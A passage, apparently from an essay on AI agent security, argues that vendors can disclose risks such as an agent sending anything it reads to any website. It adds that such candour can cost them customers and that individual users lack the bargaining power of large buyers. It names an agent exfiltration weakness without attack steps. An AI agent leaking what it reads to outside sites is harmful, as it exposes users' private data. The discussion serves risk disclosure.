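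If a limit would ruin the product, the vendor can still make a checkable statement by disclosing the risk. "This agent can send anything it reads to any website" is unattractive, but it is clear and a customer can plan around it. However, a vendor that writes this may lose customers to a rival with the same weakness and a vaguer description. A large buyer can reduce the rival's advantage by asking both companies the same questions and writing the answers into the contract, but someone choosing an assistant for a personal mailbox doesn't have that bargaining power.
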